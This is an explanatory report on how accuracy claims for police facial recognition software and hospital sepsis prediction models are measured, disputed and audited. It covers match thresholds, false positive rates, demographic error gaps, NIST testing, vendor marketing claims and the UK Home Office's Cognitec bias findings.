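# How accuracy claims for police facial recognition and clinical AI are produced, contested and audited

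## What an accuracy figure measures

Police forces use facial recognition software to identify unknown faces, and hospitals use predictive software to warn staff which patients are about to become seriously ill. Sellers, test laboratories and buyers publish accuracy figures for both, and figures for the same product can differ widely. Epic Systems, whose software more than half of US hospitals use, reported a score of 76% to 83% for its model for predicting sepsis (a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs). Researchers at the University of Michigan ran the model on nearly 40,000 stays at their own hospital and got 63%, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

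Epic and the Michigan group defined sepsis differently, and neither had miscounted. Epic had built its model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis. The Michigan group used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded warnings that came after a doctor had already stepped in. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on an imprecise definition of a sepsis case. Testers call the independently established right answer the *ground truth*, and an accuracy figure depends on how they define it.

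### How a face search works

A search begins with a *probe image*, the picture of the unknown person. The software finds the face, crops and straightens it, and converts it into a *template*, a string of numbers that represents its features. These steps come from *Rekognition face matching*, Amazon Web Services' explanation of its own product. Each maker has its own kind of template. A force that changes its algorithm has to remake every template from the original photographs, according to the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), part of the professional guidance for police in England and Wales.

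The software then compares the probe's template with those of known people in the *reference database*. Each comparison produces a *similarity score*, the software's numerical rating of how alike the two faces are. Whoever runs the system chooses a *match threshold*, the score above which it reports a possible match. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, explains in *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) that a higher threshold flags fewer innocent people but misses more wanted people.

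In *live facial recognition*, a camera on a van or lamppost films passers-by, and the software compares each face in real time with a *watchlist*, a database the police draw up for that operation. If a similarity score is above the threshold, the software raises an alert, and an officer compares the two pictures and decides whether to approach the person. *Retrospective facial recognition* is used after the event. An investigator submits a still, for example from a doorbell camera, and the software searches a far larger database, such as the UK's Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records according to a 2026 briefing by POST, Parliament's science and technology office. The software returns a list of the most similar faces, which a trained operator checks by eye.

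Such a list can be empty only if a threshold is set. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the Cognitec software behind that database for *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). With no threshold set, it ran 3,513 searches for people who had a picture in a test database of about 180,000, and the right face came first in 3,510 of them (99.91%). With the same setting, a search for someone who is not in the database also returns a full list, and everyone on it is the wrong person.

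So testers run two kinds of search and keep the results separate. Searches for people who are in the reference database give the *true positive identification rate* (TPIR), the share in which the right person's picture reaches the threshold. Searches for people who are not in it give the *false positive identification rate* (FPIR), the share in which anybody's picture reaches the threshold. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes this procedure. It was published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs a continuing test of face recognition algorithms. NIST reports misses instead of hits, so a TPIR of 90% appears as a miss rate of 10%.

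### One system, four percentages

Suppose 10,000 people walk past a police camera, 100 of them are on the watchlist, and every alert triggered by a listed person identifies them correctly.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the watchlist | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not on the watchlist | 60 | 9,840 | 9,900 |
| Total | 150 | 9,850 | 10,000 |

The TPIR comes from the top row, where 90 of the 100 listed people set off an alert, or 90%. The FPIR comes from the row beneath it, and is 60 of 9,900, or 0.6%. The *positive predictive value* is the share of all alerts that are correct. It comes from the alert column, and is 90 of 150, or 60%. Overall accuracy is the share of all outcomes that are correct, including those where the system correctly gave no alert. It is 9,930 of 10,000, or 99.3%.

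Any of these figures could truthfully appear in a brochure, but the 99.3% is the least informative, although it is the most impressive. A system that never raised an alert would still be right about 9,900 of the 10,000 people, an accuracy of 99%. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes the same effect in medicine, where the rarer the condition, the easier it is to reach a high accuracy by declaring everybody healthy.

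The 90% is the chance that the system flags a wanted person who walks past the camera, and the 60% is the chance that a person it has flagged is wanted. The two are easy to confuse because both seem to measure how often the system is right. An officer responding to an alert needs the 60%, because the officer knows only that the system has flagged someone. That figure also depends on the crowd. If fewer wanted people walked past, it would be lower for the same software on the same setting.

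Two rates with the same name can still have different denominators. The College of Policing equates its "false alert rate" with the FPIR, but divides by everyone who passes the camera, including people on the watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory divides only by searches for people who are absent from the database. On the counts above, the two methods give 0.60% and 0.61%, a difference that hardly matters, but it would matter in a trial where the testers sent many listed people past the camera.

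The percentages are also averages over everyone tested, so they do not show *demographic variation*, a difference in error rates between groups of different ethnicity, sex or age. In the Cognitec test, the FPIR at a threshold of 0.8 was 2.7% overall, but 0.04% for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects.

### The same counts on a hospital ward

The same arithmetic applies if the crowd is 10,000 patients, of whom 100 go on to develop sepsis, and the alert is an alarm on a nurse's screen, but some of the names change. The 90% is now the *sensitivity*, the share of people with the condition whom the system flags. Instead of the FPIR, doctors usually report its complement, the *specificity*, which is the share of people without the condition whom the system does not flag, here 9,840 of 9,900, or 99.4%. Positive predictive value is called the same thing in both fields.

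One common clinical figure, the *AUC* ("area under the curve"), does not belong in the table. It is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model scores two patients with sepsis at 60 and 20, and two without it at 30 and 10. The sick patient has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a sick patient and a well one (the exception is 20 against 30), so the AUC is 0.75. The calculation uses no threshold. As Van Calster and colleagues point out, dividing every score by 100 leaves the AUC the same, even if no patient now scores high enough to set off the alarm.

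Epic's 76% to 83% and Michigan's 63% were AUCs written as percentages. Anyone who reads 63% as a modest exam mark will overrate it, because random guessing would score 50%. The Michigan result was 13 points above chance, half the 26-point margin at the bottom of Epic's range.

A model can have a high AUC and still raise mostly false alarms. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's model on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, so this time the outside test broadly supported the company's figures. But at the alert threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC of the four, but a smaller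 share of its alarms were correct than at Oregon Health & Science University, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

This model gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes, so its accuracy figure also depends on whether patients or individual scores are counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures for the same 31,951 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.86 when calculated from each patient's highest score before sepsis set in, and 0.62 when every score was counted separately.

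### Why 80% similar does not mean 80% accurate

A similarity score rates how alike two pictures are, while an accuracy rate is calculated from many comparisons whose correct answers are already known. People confuse them partly because some developers put the score on a scale from 0 to 100, which makes it look like a percentage. Developers choose their own scales, and NIST lists others that run from 0 to 1 or from 300 to 10,000. The National Physical Laboratory's *Idemia NPL Equitability Report* (2025) uses score thresholds such as 3052 and 3981. NIST warns against reading a similarity score on any scale as the probability of a match.

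A threshold of 80% does not by itself show how often a facial recognition system will be wrong. With the threshold at 0.80, the Cognitec software found 99.0% of the people who were in the database and returned a wrong person in 2.7% of the searches for people who were not. In 2018 the ACLU, a US civil liberties group, used Amazon's software at its default threshold of 80% to compare pictures of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, and got 28 wrong matches, about 5%. Wood (2018) replied for Amazon, in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, that 80% suited general uses and that police should set 99% or more. These results do not rank the two products, because the photographs and databases differed.

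Even sources that should know better sometimes confuse similarity scores with match probability or accuracy. In one explanation, AWS describes the score as a measure of how likely it is that two faces belong to one person, an interpretation NIST rules out, and then cautions that even 99% similarity does not guarantee a match. POST writes of an "accuracy threshold" of 0.6 in some live police systems. When the Delhi Police disclosed that it counts scores of 80% as positive matches, a national newspaper reported 80% accuracy. Biometric Update's *Indian police using 80 percent facial recognition confidence threshold* (2022) pointed out this error but needed a correction on the same point.

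Some clinical models output a probability, which testers can check against actual outcomes. ADNEX, for example, estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, Van Calster and colleagues counted 23% more cancers than the sum of the model's probabilities. The model still ranked the women well by risk, with an AUC of 0.91.

### Who issues the figures

A *vendor figure* is an accuracy number from the company that sells the system. The company has the ground truth for its test pictures, because it knows who is in them, but not for pictures from the customer's cameras. AWS cites an evaluation by iBeta, an accredited laboratory, on sharp, well-lit photographs with the threshold at 95. In the worst of six groups by skin tone and gender, 99.97% of the pairs showing the same person matched. At least 99.9998% of the pairs showing different people did not match. These are rates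 per pair, but a search compares the probe with everyone in the database, and each comparison can produce an error. If errors were independent, a rate of about one false match in 830,000 pairs would produce a wrong match in roughly 3% of searches through 25,000 strangers. AWS advises customers to test on their own pictures, and it has suspended police use of the product in criminal investigations.

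Test laboratories such as NIST and the National Physical Laboratory know the ground truth because they work with pictures of people whose identities are on file. The probes in the Cognitec test were mostly good photographs of 401 volunteers, who came from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. Such a test does not measure how well the software performs on a force's own CCTV stills. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) therefore treats NIST's results as a starting point and recommends measuring the algorithm on operationally realistic data.

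An *operator figure* comes from the police force or hospital that uses the system. A force measures accuracy with real crowds and its own cameras, but has only part of the ground truth. POST reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 live alerts by London's Metropolitan Police in 2024–25 were correct, a positive predictive value of 99.5%. "Correct" can mean more than one thing, because the College of Policing defines an alert as "true" once someone judges that the two images show the same person, and "confirmed" only after officers have spoken to that person. The records also omit any wanted person who walked past without setting off an alert, because nobody knew they were there. A force therefore has no TPIR of its own unless it sends people it knows, such as its own staff, past the camera.

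A hospital is better placed to count misses because the patients an alarm missed are still in its files, which later show whether they had sepsis. These records make *external validation* possible, in which people other than a model's maker test the finished model on data from a place or time that played no part in building it. The Michigan researchers could count misses as well as false alarms because they worked at the hospital that held the records. Without such access, even an independent auditor has only the figures that the seller or operator chooses to release. Auditors who can see the records must still decide what counts as a case.

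## How vendors and test laboratories arrive at a headline figure

Many of the accuracy figures that sellers of face search software advertise come from the one-to-many part of NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, which was called the Face Recognition Vendor Test until 2023. A one-to-many search looks for a face in a reference database, while a one-to-one comparison checks whether two pictures show the same person. The test is free and open to developers from any country, and NIST sells no software of its own, so a good result counts for more than one from a company's own trial.

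### What the developer submits

A developer sends NIST a finished algorithm. NIST runs it as a black box on photographs and records the scores. It withholds the photographs so that nobody can tune software to them. The result is not a certification, according to *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by one of the NIST scientists behind the tests. The algorithm may not be on sale, either. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7* (Grother, Hom and colleagues, 2021) describes the submissions as prototypes from the companies' research laboratories.

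Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a Lithuanian developer's commentary on its own results, describes the sets of photographs, which differ greatly in quality. The mugshots are sharp frontal pictures taken in a controlled setting, and the profile pictures come from the same sessions. The webcam pictures come from cheap cameras and measure only 240 pixels square. Border officers took another set at crossing points, often against strong background light. The hardest set comes from immigration kiosks, where a fixed camera above a touchscreen takes the picture without checking the pose. Most people are looking down at the screen, and the frame cuts off part of some tall people's faces.

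NIST scores each algorithm in two ways. For "identification" it adjusts the threshold until the false positive identification rate is 0.3%, then reports the miss rate. Fixing the false positive rate makes algorithms comparable even though each scores similarity on its own scale. For "investigation" it sets no threshold and counts a miss whenever the right person is not first on the list. NIST recommends the first measure for automated uses such as boarding an aircraft, where false matches must be rare, and the second for police inquiries in which a person reviews the candidates.

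### One algorithm, many results

In March 2023, Neurotechnology published its results for all the picture sets, including the unflattering ones, next to the best competitor's. The percentages below are miss rates.

| Pictures compared | Database | Neurotechnology, FPIR 0.3% | Best competitor, FPIR 0.3% | Neurotechnology, first rank | Best competitor, first rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshot with mugshot | 1.6 million | 0.26% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
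| Mugshot with mugshot | 12 million | 0.65% | 0.12% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Webcam with mugshot | 1.6 million | 1.82% | 0.65% | 0.77% | 0.54% |
| Border with border, 10 or more years apart | 1.6 million | 6.82% | 1.23% | 1.22% | 0.45% |
| Profile with mugshot | 1.6 million | 16.00% | 5.89% | 5.81% | 5.17% |
| Kiosk with visa photo | 1.6 million | 24.12% | 4.77% | 5.10% | 3.87% |

The same algorithm missed more than 90 times as many people on kiosk pictures as on mugshots, with databases of the same size and the same false positive identification rate (FPIR). Increasing the mugshot database from 1.6 million to 12 million multiplied its misses by only two and a half. The scoring rule also matters most when the pictures are poor. On kiosk pictures, Neurotechnology's misses fell from 24% to 5% when the threshold was removed, because in many searches the right person ranked first but scored below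 the threshold.

A high rank on mugshots is therefore a weak guide to performance on harder pictures. Neurotechnology was 0.16 percentage points behind the leader on mugshots and 19 points behind on kiosk pictures. Grother, Hom and colleagues found a similar reversal when they simulated passengers boarding flights. Two NEC algorithms had been the most accurate on mugshots in 2018, but a Microsoft algorithm of the same date did better on airport photographs. Accuracy in one-to-one tests also depends on image quality. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* found that 233 of 503 algorithms were more than 99% accurate when comparing a carefully posed photograph with a visa photograph. None reached 99% when NIST compared unposed pictures with kiosk pictures.

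None of the sets in the table consists of street CCTV. NIST ran a separate evaluation in 2024 for video of people who are not cooperating with the camera, and planned to publish the report in 2025.

The best current software can match much worse pictures than earlier software could. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself into a database with 12 million other people and searched it with ten algorithms. They ranked him first, with a high score, from pictures taken up to 17 years later, including one with his head turned 90 degrees. Another picture still left him outside the first 50 candidates. He says face search succeeds "100% of the time" if the algorithm is recent and among the leaders, the person is in the database with a picture that is not too old, and the probe picture is unmanipulated and of reasonable quality. In a police inquiry, nobody knows beforehand whether the database contains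 such a picture of the person.

### From the result to the press release

In 2023 Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported that the French company Idemia "correctly matched 99.88 percent of 12 million faces". The 99.88% appears to be 100 minus 0.12%, the leader's miss rate in the second row of the table. However, the percentage is a share of searches, and the 12 million faces are the database that NIST searched. The headline figure also omits the FPIR of 0.3% at which NIST measured the miss rate, and a reader could easily mistake it for a positive predictive value.

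With this many categories, several companies can truthfully claim to lead at the same time. In March 2025 ROC (2025), the Denver company formerly called Rank One Computing, announced top-tier results for mugshots, visa checks and border matching under a headline that put it first. By April the Japanese company NEC had the lowest error rate on 12 million mugshots, 0.07%, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. NEC led three categories and came second in the other five. In July Innovatrics (2025) said its results had stood out in the webcam and visa-border categories. In September ROC (2025) made the narrower claim of being the leading American-made solution.

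In February 2026 an algorithm that QazSmartVision had submitted at the end of 2024 still had the lowest miss rate in several categories, according to Biometric Update's *STCon edges in among established facial recognition accuracy leaders in NIST 1:N*. Most recently, in August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had placed first in every mugshot test, including the one with 12 million identities, and on visa-border pictures, where it made over 40% fewer errors than its own 2025 submission. The size of such an improvement also depends on the category. One developer's upgrade reduced errors by 6.9% in a one-to-one test on kiosk pictures and by 66.6% in searches with profile pictures, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* (2025).

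The software version can matter more than the maker's name. NIST (2020) noted that one NEC submission prepared templates much faster than another but missed twenty times as many people. In the boarding simulation, with 420 passengers per flight and one stored picture of each, Idemia's algorithm of June 2018 missed 8.13% of travellers and its algorithm of March 2021 missed 0.15%. An agency that bought the 2018 software and never upgraded could quote Idemia's current rank while using far less accurate software. Britain's Police National Database has run on an outdated version of Cognitec's software. Grother lists the use of old algorithms as a risk and advises customers to write regular upgrades into their contracts.

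### Error rates by demographic group

Reporting by demographic group began with *Gender Shades* (2018), a study of software that labels a face as male or female. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries through three commercial products. The products mislabelled up to 34.7% of the darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. The study did not test face searches, but the press widely quoted its highest figure as the error rate of facial recognition.

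NIST's demographic report of December 2019 tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The main finding was that, for many but not all of the algorithms, false positive rates differed much more between demographic groups than miss rates did. In one-to-many searches of FBI mugshots, NIST found higher false positive rates for African American women. It also found that the most equitable algorithms were among the most accurate.

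NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019) describes a one-to-many test on a database of 800,000 Black and 800,000 white men aged 21 to 40, which removes the effects of age, sex and unequal group sizes. NIST chose the threshold that gave a particular false positive identification rate for white men, then measured the error rates for Black men at the same threshold. It repeated this for men and women of each race. NIST designed the test to isolate one factor at a time, not to resemble a police database.

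The security industry drew a favourable conclusion, much of which was sound. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* (February 2020) pointed out that the most quoted "bias" figure came from gender labelling, and that six suppliers of search algorithms, including some that served the FBI and US border control, had "undetectable" differences in false positives. Large ratios could also come from tiny rates. In one of NIST's examples, an algorithm falsely matched Black women ten times as often as white men, but still in only 0.1% of pairs. The paper also suggested that some gaps might have causes other than ethnicity, because one of the most accurate algorithms had a false match rate of about 1% for people born in Somalia and 0.07% for people born in neighbouring Ethiopia. *The Critics Were Wrong*, from the Washington think tank ITIF,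 added that the worst algorithms made the overall results look worse because NIST tests anything developers submit, including laboratory experiments.

The argument that the error rates are tiny is the weakest, because errors per pair add up over a search, as they do with Amazon's software. If errors are independent, a false match rate of 0.1% per pair would produce at least one false match in 63% of searches through 1,000 other Black women. At the 0.01% rate for white men, 10% of searches through 1,000 other white men would produce at least one. An operator would choose a stricter threshold for such a search, but that alone would not close the gap between the groups. However, NIST notes that some search algorithms do not compare each pair independently and keep false alarms steady as the database grows.

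The association also argued that differences in false positives are "immaterial" to police investigations, since every search returns a fixed number of candidates whatever their scores. That is correct for searches without a threshold, but not for live facial recognition, which needs one, or for products such as Clearview AI's, which in Grother's illustration first returns only candidates above a set score and then lets the user lower the threshold. The association wrote that no American police search had ever contributed to a mistaken arrest. Before the end of that year, reporters had described two such arrests, those of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey.

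NIST now routinely publishes each algorithm's error rates by demographic group. Its current one-to-many tables, which it explained in December 2025, compare men and women from four regions of birth, using good-quality application photographs as probes. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for East European women is 0.2%. In one of its examples, the rate for East Asian women is about 200 times as high, which would be around 40% of searches. Part of the gap arises because the database holds over three times as many East Asian women as East European women, so there are more chances of a false match, but this leaves most of the gap unexplained. In another example, no group's rate is more than three times that of East European women.

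IDEMIA Public Security advertises itself as "Top Tier in Fairness" for false positives, a claim about this kind of comparison. NIST warns that the results in its false positive table do not apply to other databases. In one-to-one tests, a single product's false match rate can vary widely between demographic groups. At one fixed threshold, an Innovatrics algorithm falsely matched about one in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 and one in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

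Critics have objected that NIST's test photographs are too good to represent real use. NIST agrees that poor lighting and bad camera angles increase missed matches, sometimes more for one group than another. But it says gaps in false positives appear even with excellent photographs, because developers trained their software on too narrow a range of faces. Whether poor photographs widen or narrow those gaps depends on the algorithm, and NIST considers the question open.

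### Clearview AI's 100%

Some vendors have relied on tests they arranged themselves. Clearview AI sells police a face search engine built on billions of photographs copied from websites. In October 2019 it was tested by a panel the company had assembled: Jonathan Lippman, a former chief judge of New York State, the technologist Nicholas Cassimatis and the urban policy analyst Aaron Renn. They searched a database of 2.8 billion pictures for 834 members of Congress and of the California and Texas legislatures. They reported a correct match for every legislator, rated the software 100% accurate and reported no difference in accuracy between racial groups. The panel said it had followed the method the ACLU used to test Amazon's facial recognition software.

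The ACLU rejected the comparison. In its own test the politicians were absent from the database, so every match was an error. Clearview's panel searched for people whose pictures were in the database, so every search had a correct match. The panel estimated a TPIR and advertised it as accuracy but, as the ACLU pointed out, did not measure the FPIR. Its probes were also official portraits, whereas police often have only a frame from a security camera. The TPIR estimate is itself uncertain, since 834 successes in a row are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.4%.

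Clearview itself claimed less for police use, telling *The New York Times* in January 2020 that its tool found matches up to 75% of the time. Its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, blamed failed searches on surveillance cameras mounted too high for a good view of the face. The company later submitted its software to NIST. Grother's talk includes results for its February 2024 algorithm, which searched 1.6 million border photographs for people whose stored picture had been taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. It missed 15.5% of the females and 22.3% of the males. This is one of the hardest tests for any algorithm, because teenagers' faces change quickly, so the results are a poor guide to searches for adults. But they do show that the 100% figure held only for the panel's pictures.

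### IntelliVision's "zero bias"

In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, announced a complaint over unsupported accuracy claims by IntelliVision, a Californian company whose software lets people unlock home security panels with their faces. *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, quotes the company's advertising from 2018 to 2024, which claimed "one of the highest accuracy rates on the market" and "zero gender or racial bias", which it attributed to training on millions of faces from around the world. IntelliVision also told customers that photographs and videos could not fool the system, according to the FTC's guidance to the trade, *Selling facial recognition technology or other biometric information technologies* (Ensor, 2024).

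IntelliVision had submitted an algorithm to NIST, and the FTC used the public results to show that the software was "not one of the top-performing algorithms". According to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*, the company had trained its software on pictures of about 100,000 people, not the millions it had advertised. The FTC also alleged that the company lacked adequate support for its claim about photographs and videos.

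IntelliVision settled, so no court ruled on the evidence. The order, which the FTC made final in January 2025, bars the company from misrepresenting its software's accuracy or its performance across genders, ethnicities and skin tones. Any claim that the software is free of bias must now rest on "competent and reliable testing", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *FTC Order Prohibits Facial Recognition Tech’s Unbacked Claims* (2024). The order binds only IntelliVision, but other sellers have Ensor's guidance, which advises them in its title to "stick to the facts".

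## How the match threshold changes the result

NIST chooses the threshold for each algorithm it tests, but a police force has to choose its own, and a product's accuracy figures change with the threshold. Britain has published an unusually full set of figures for version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID, the software that searches the Police National Database. The Home Office commissioned the tests from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), and the results started a dispute over which threshold the police should use.

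### The same software at six settings

The laboratory split its database of about 180,000 custody photographs evenly between Asian, Black and white men and women. It ran 3,513 searches for people who had a picture in the database and 3,914 for people whose picture it had left out.

| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR | Right faces missed, of 3,513 | Searches with a wrong result, of 3,914 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
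| None | 99.91% | 100% | 3 | 3,914 |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 7 | 1,276 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 18 | 513 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 35 | 106 |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 91 | 8 |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 285 | 0 |

The counts below the first row are approximate because they come from multiplying the percentages by the number of searches. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 loses about 28 correct faces and removes about 1,170 wrong results, which looks worthwhile. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 loses another 250 correct faces and removes the last 106 wrong results. Whether this second increase is worthwhile depends on the crime, how many officers are free to check candidates, and how much harm a wrong candidate is likely to suffer.

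The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test gives a single accuracy figure. At the setting the police use, the algorithm returns a match in "over 99%" of searches when the person in the probe image is in the database. The first four rows of the table all have TPIRs of at least 99%, but their FPIRs range from 2.7% to 100%. The claim would therefore be true whether the software returned a wrong face in about one in 37 searches for people who are not in the database or in all of them, because the TPIR only counts searches for people who are in it.

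### Which groups the errors fall on

The gap in FPIR at a threshold of 0.80, with 0.04% for white subjects against 5.5% for Black subjects, conceals a large difference between the sexes. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. Looser settings raised the rate for everyone:

| Person in the probe image | FPIR at 0.80 | FPIR at 0.75 | FPIR at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
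| White woman | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| Black man | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Asian man | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Asian woman | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Black woman | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |

The size of the bias also depends on the threshold. Newspapers reported that the software wrongly matched Black women almost 100 times as often as white women, which is the ratio at 0.80. At 0.70 the ratio is under five, although the gap grows from about 10 percentage points to 57. The large ratios are also uncertain because so few white subjects set off a false match. The 0.04% rate for white subjects has a standard error of 0.04% and probably comes from a single search, so a second false match would have roughly halved the ratio. The evidence that a gap exists is much stronger, because the laboratory put the probability of so large a difference arising by chance at under one in 1,000.

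A false match in a retrospective search harms the person wrongly listed, not the person in the probe image, who is not in the database. The two usually have the same sex and ethnicity. The laboratory estimated how often false matches would occur, and whom they would affect, at a threshold of 0.70 if the probes had the same mix of people as police arrests in England and Wales. About 13% of searches for people not in the database would return somebody. Asian men would make up 27% of the top-ranked wrong candidates, but 7% of the arrests in the laboratory's data. Black women would make up 9%, against 1% of arrests, and white men 29%, against 69%. The laboratory noted that changing the mix of probes can alter these shares more than the algorithm's own bias does.

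Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed every false match in the test, and so removed the bias in false matches. It also opened a gap between groups in the true positive identification rate (TPIR), which was 98% for Asian subjects, 91% for white subjects and 87% for Black subjects, including 83% for Black men. The laboratory counts a miss as having little effect on the person pictured, because a suspect loses nothing when the software misses them, but a miss may matter to the victim of the crime.

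### What the photographs leave untested

The volunteers' photographs in the NPL test were much better than most stills from CCTV or doorbells. The lighting varied, but every face was in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. The photographers retook any blurred phone pictures. The reference pictures came from the same 2022 collection, so the faces had hardly aged.

Picture quality affects the choice of threshold because it changes the scores. A blurred picture of the right man may score 0.6 where a sharp one would score 0.9, so a threshold that missed 8% of the correct matches in the laboratory could miss far more in a police station. The laboratory acknowledged that a force may have to tune the threshold to the pictures it uses, and that setting cannot be read from the laboratory's table.

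The test database was also about a hundredth the size of the real one, which the Home Office puts at 19 million images. If every comparison had the same independent chance of a false match, an FPIR of 0.2% with 180,000 images would rise to about 19% with 19 million. The true increase is probably smaller, because false matches tend to cluster on a few probes whose faces resemble many others, but the 0.2% is not a reliable estimate for the national database.

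The testers also had an advantage over investigators because they knew who was in each picture and could tell when a result was odd. For 28 probes with odd first results, they marked the position of the eyes by hand, using a feature that police operators also have. The test did not measure the work of the trained operators who review each list in practice.

### The 2024 reversal

Police chiefs had known of the bias since September 2024, although the published report is dated October 2025, according to *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey's investigation for Liberty Investigates and the *Guardian*, based on internal police documents. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the country's forces, responded by ordering a higher threshold, which cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%.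 Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month.

According to the council's documents, the change significantly reduced the impact of bias by race, age and sex, as intended, but also had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces complained that a once effective tactic now "returned results of limited benefit". The Home Office and the council have refused to disclose the threshold in use.

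A fall from 56% to 14% does not show how much police work was lost, because a potential match can be the right person or a stranger. Two invented sets of 100 searches both fit these percentages. In the first, the police pictures are as good as the laboratory's, and only 15 of the people searched for are in the database. The old threshold returns all 15, plus strangers in 41 other searches. The new one returns 14 of the 15 and no strangers, so the forces lose one right answer and 41 wrong ones. In the second set, the pictures are poor and 50 of the people are in the database. The old threshold returns 45 of them, plus strangers in 11 other searches. The new one returns only 14 of them because blurred pictures score low, so the forces lose 31 right answers.

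The documents, as Wilding and Boffey describe them, contain only the totals. The forces could have separated the two cases by taking old searches in which later evidence confirmed the suspect's identity, running them again at the higher threshold and counting how many still found the right person. Without that count, the forces' complaint shows that the stricter setting produced fewer results, but not that the missing results were useful. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, asked whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases". That question also remains open without the missing figures, since most of the lost results in the second set were correct.

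The Home Office published the results on 4 December 2025, about 15 months after police chiefs first heard of the bias. Its summary said that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include some groups in its results "in a limited set of circumstances". That description is hard to reconcile with the laboratory's figures. The bias appears when the person searched for is absent from the database and the threshold is loose enough to let false matches through. The 56% figure suggests that loose thresholds were routine in 2024, and investigators cannot rule out that the person is absent. The Home Office also cited safeguards, saying that a trained operator and then an investigating officer must look at every potential match, and that police must find other evidence before they act. It said the police had reissued the training and guidance.

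Police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces, were blunter. In a statement by the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC, 2025), four of its leads on forensics, race and technology wrote that police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards". They wrote that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design". Wilding and Boffey likewise found that forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, though nobody knows how many people police questioned after a false match. The lack of reported wrongful arrests is weak evidence either way, since someone questioned and released may never learn that a face search was the reason. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, the data protection regulator,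 complained that nobody had told it about the bias.

The Home Office also knew of problems about three years before it published NPL's results. After a software upgrade in 2021, its own tests in 2022 found a sevenfold increase in correct matches, but also more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups.

Cognitec did not dispute the results. Its marketing manager, Elke Oberg, said that the tested version dated from 2020 and that several upgrades since then had improved accuracy and "significantly minimized bias", according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The current version, 5.9, has a completely new component for finding the face in a picture. NIST's tests support part of Oberg's claim. The false match rate for the group with the most errors, West African women aged 65 and over,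 fell from 1.9% to 0.5% between Cognitec's 2018 and 2024 submissions. But Oberg placed the 2024 submission somewhere between the old police version and the current one, so the figure is only indirect evidence about version 5.9. Her defence also shifts the blame to the buyer for continuing to use the old software, and the upgrades don't help the people whom version 5.5 has listed wrongly.

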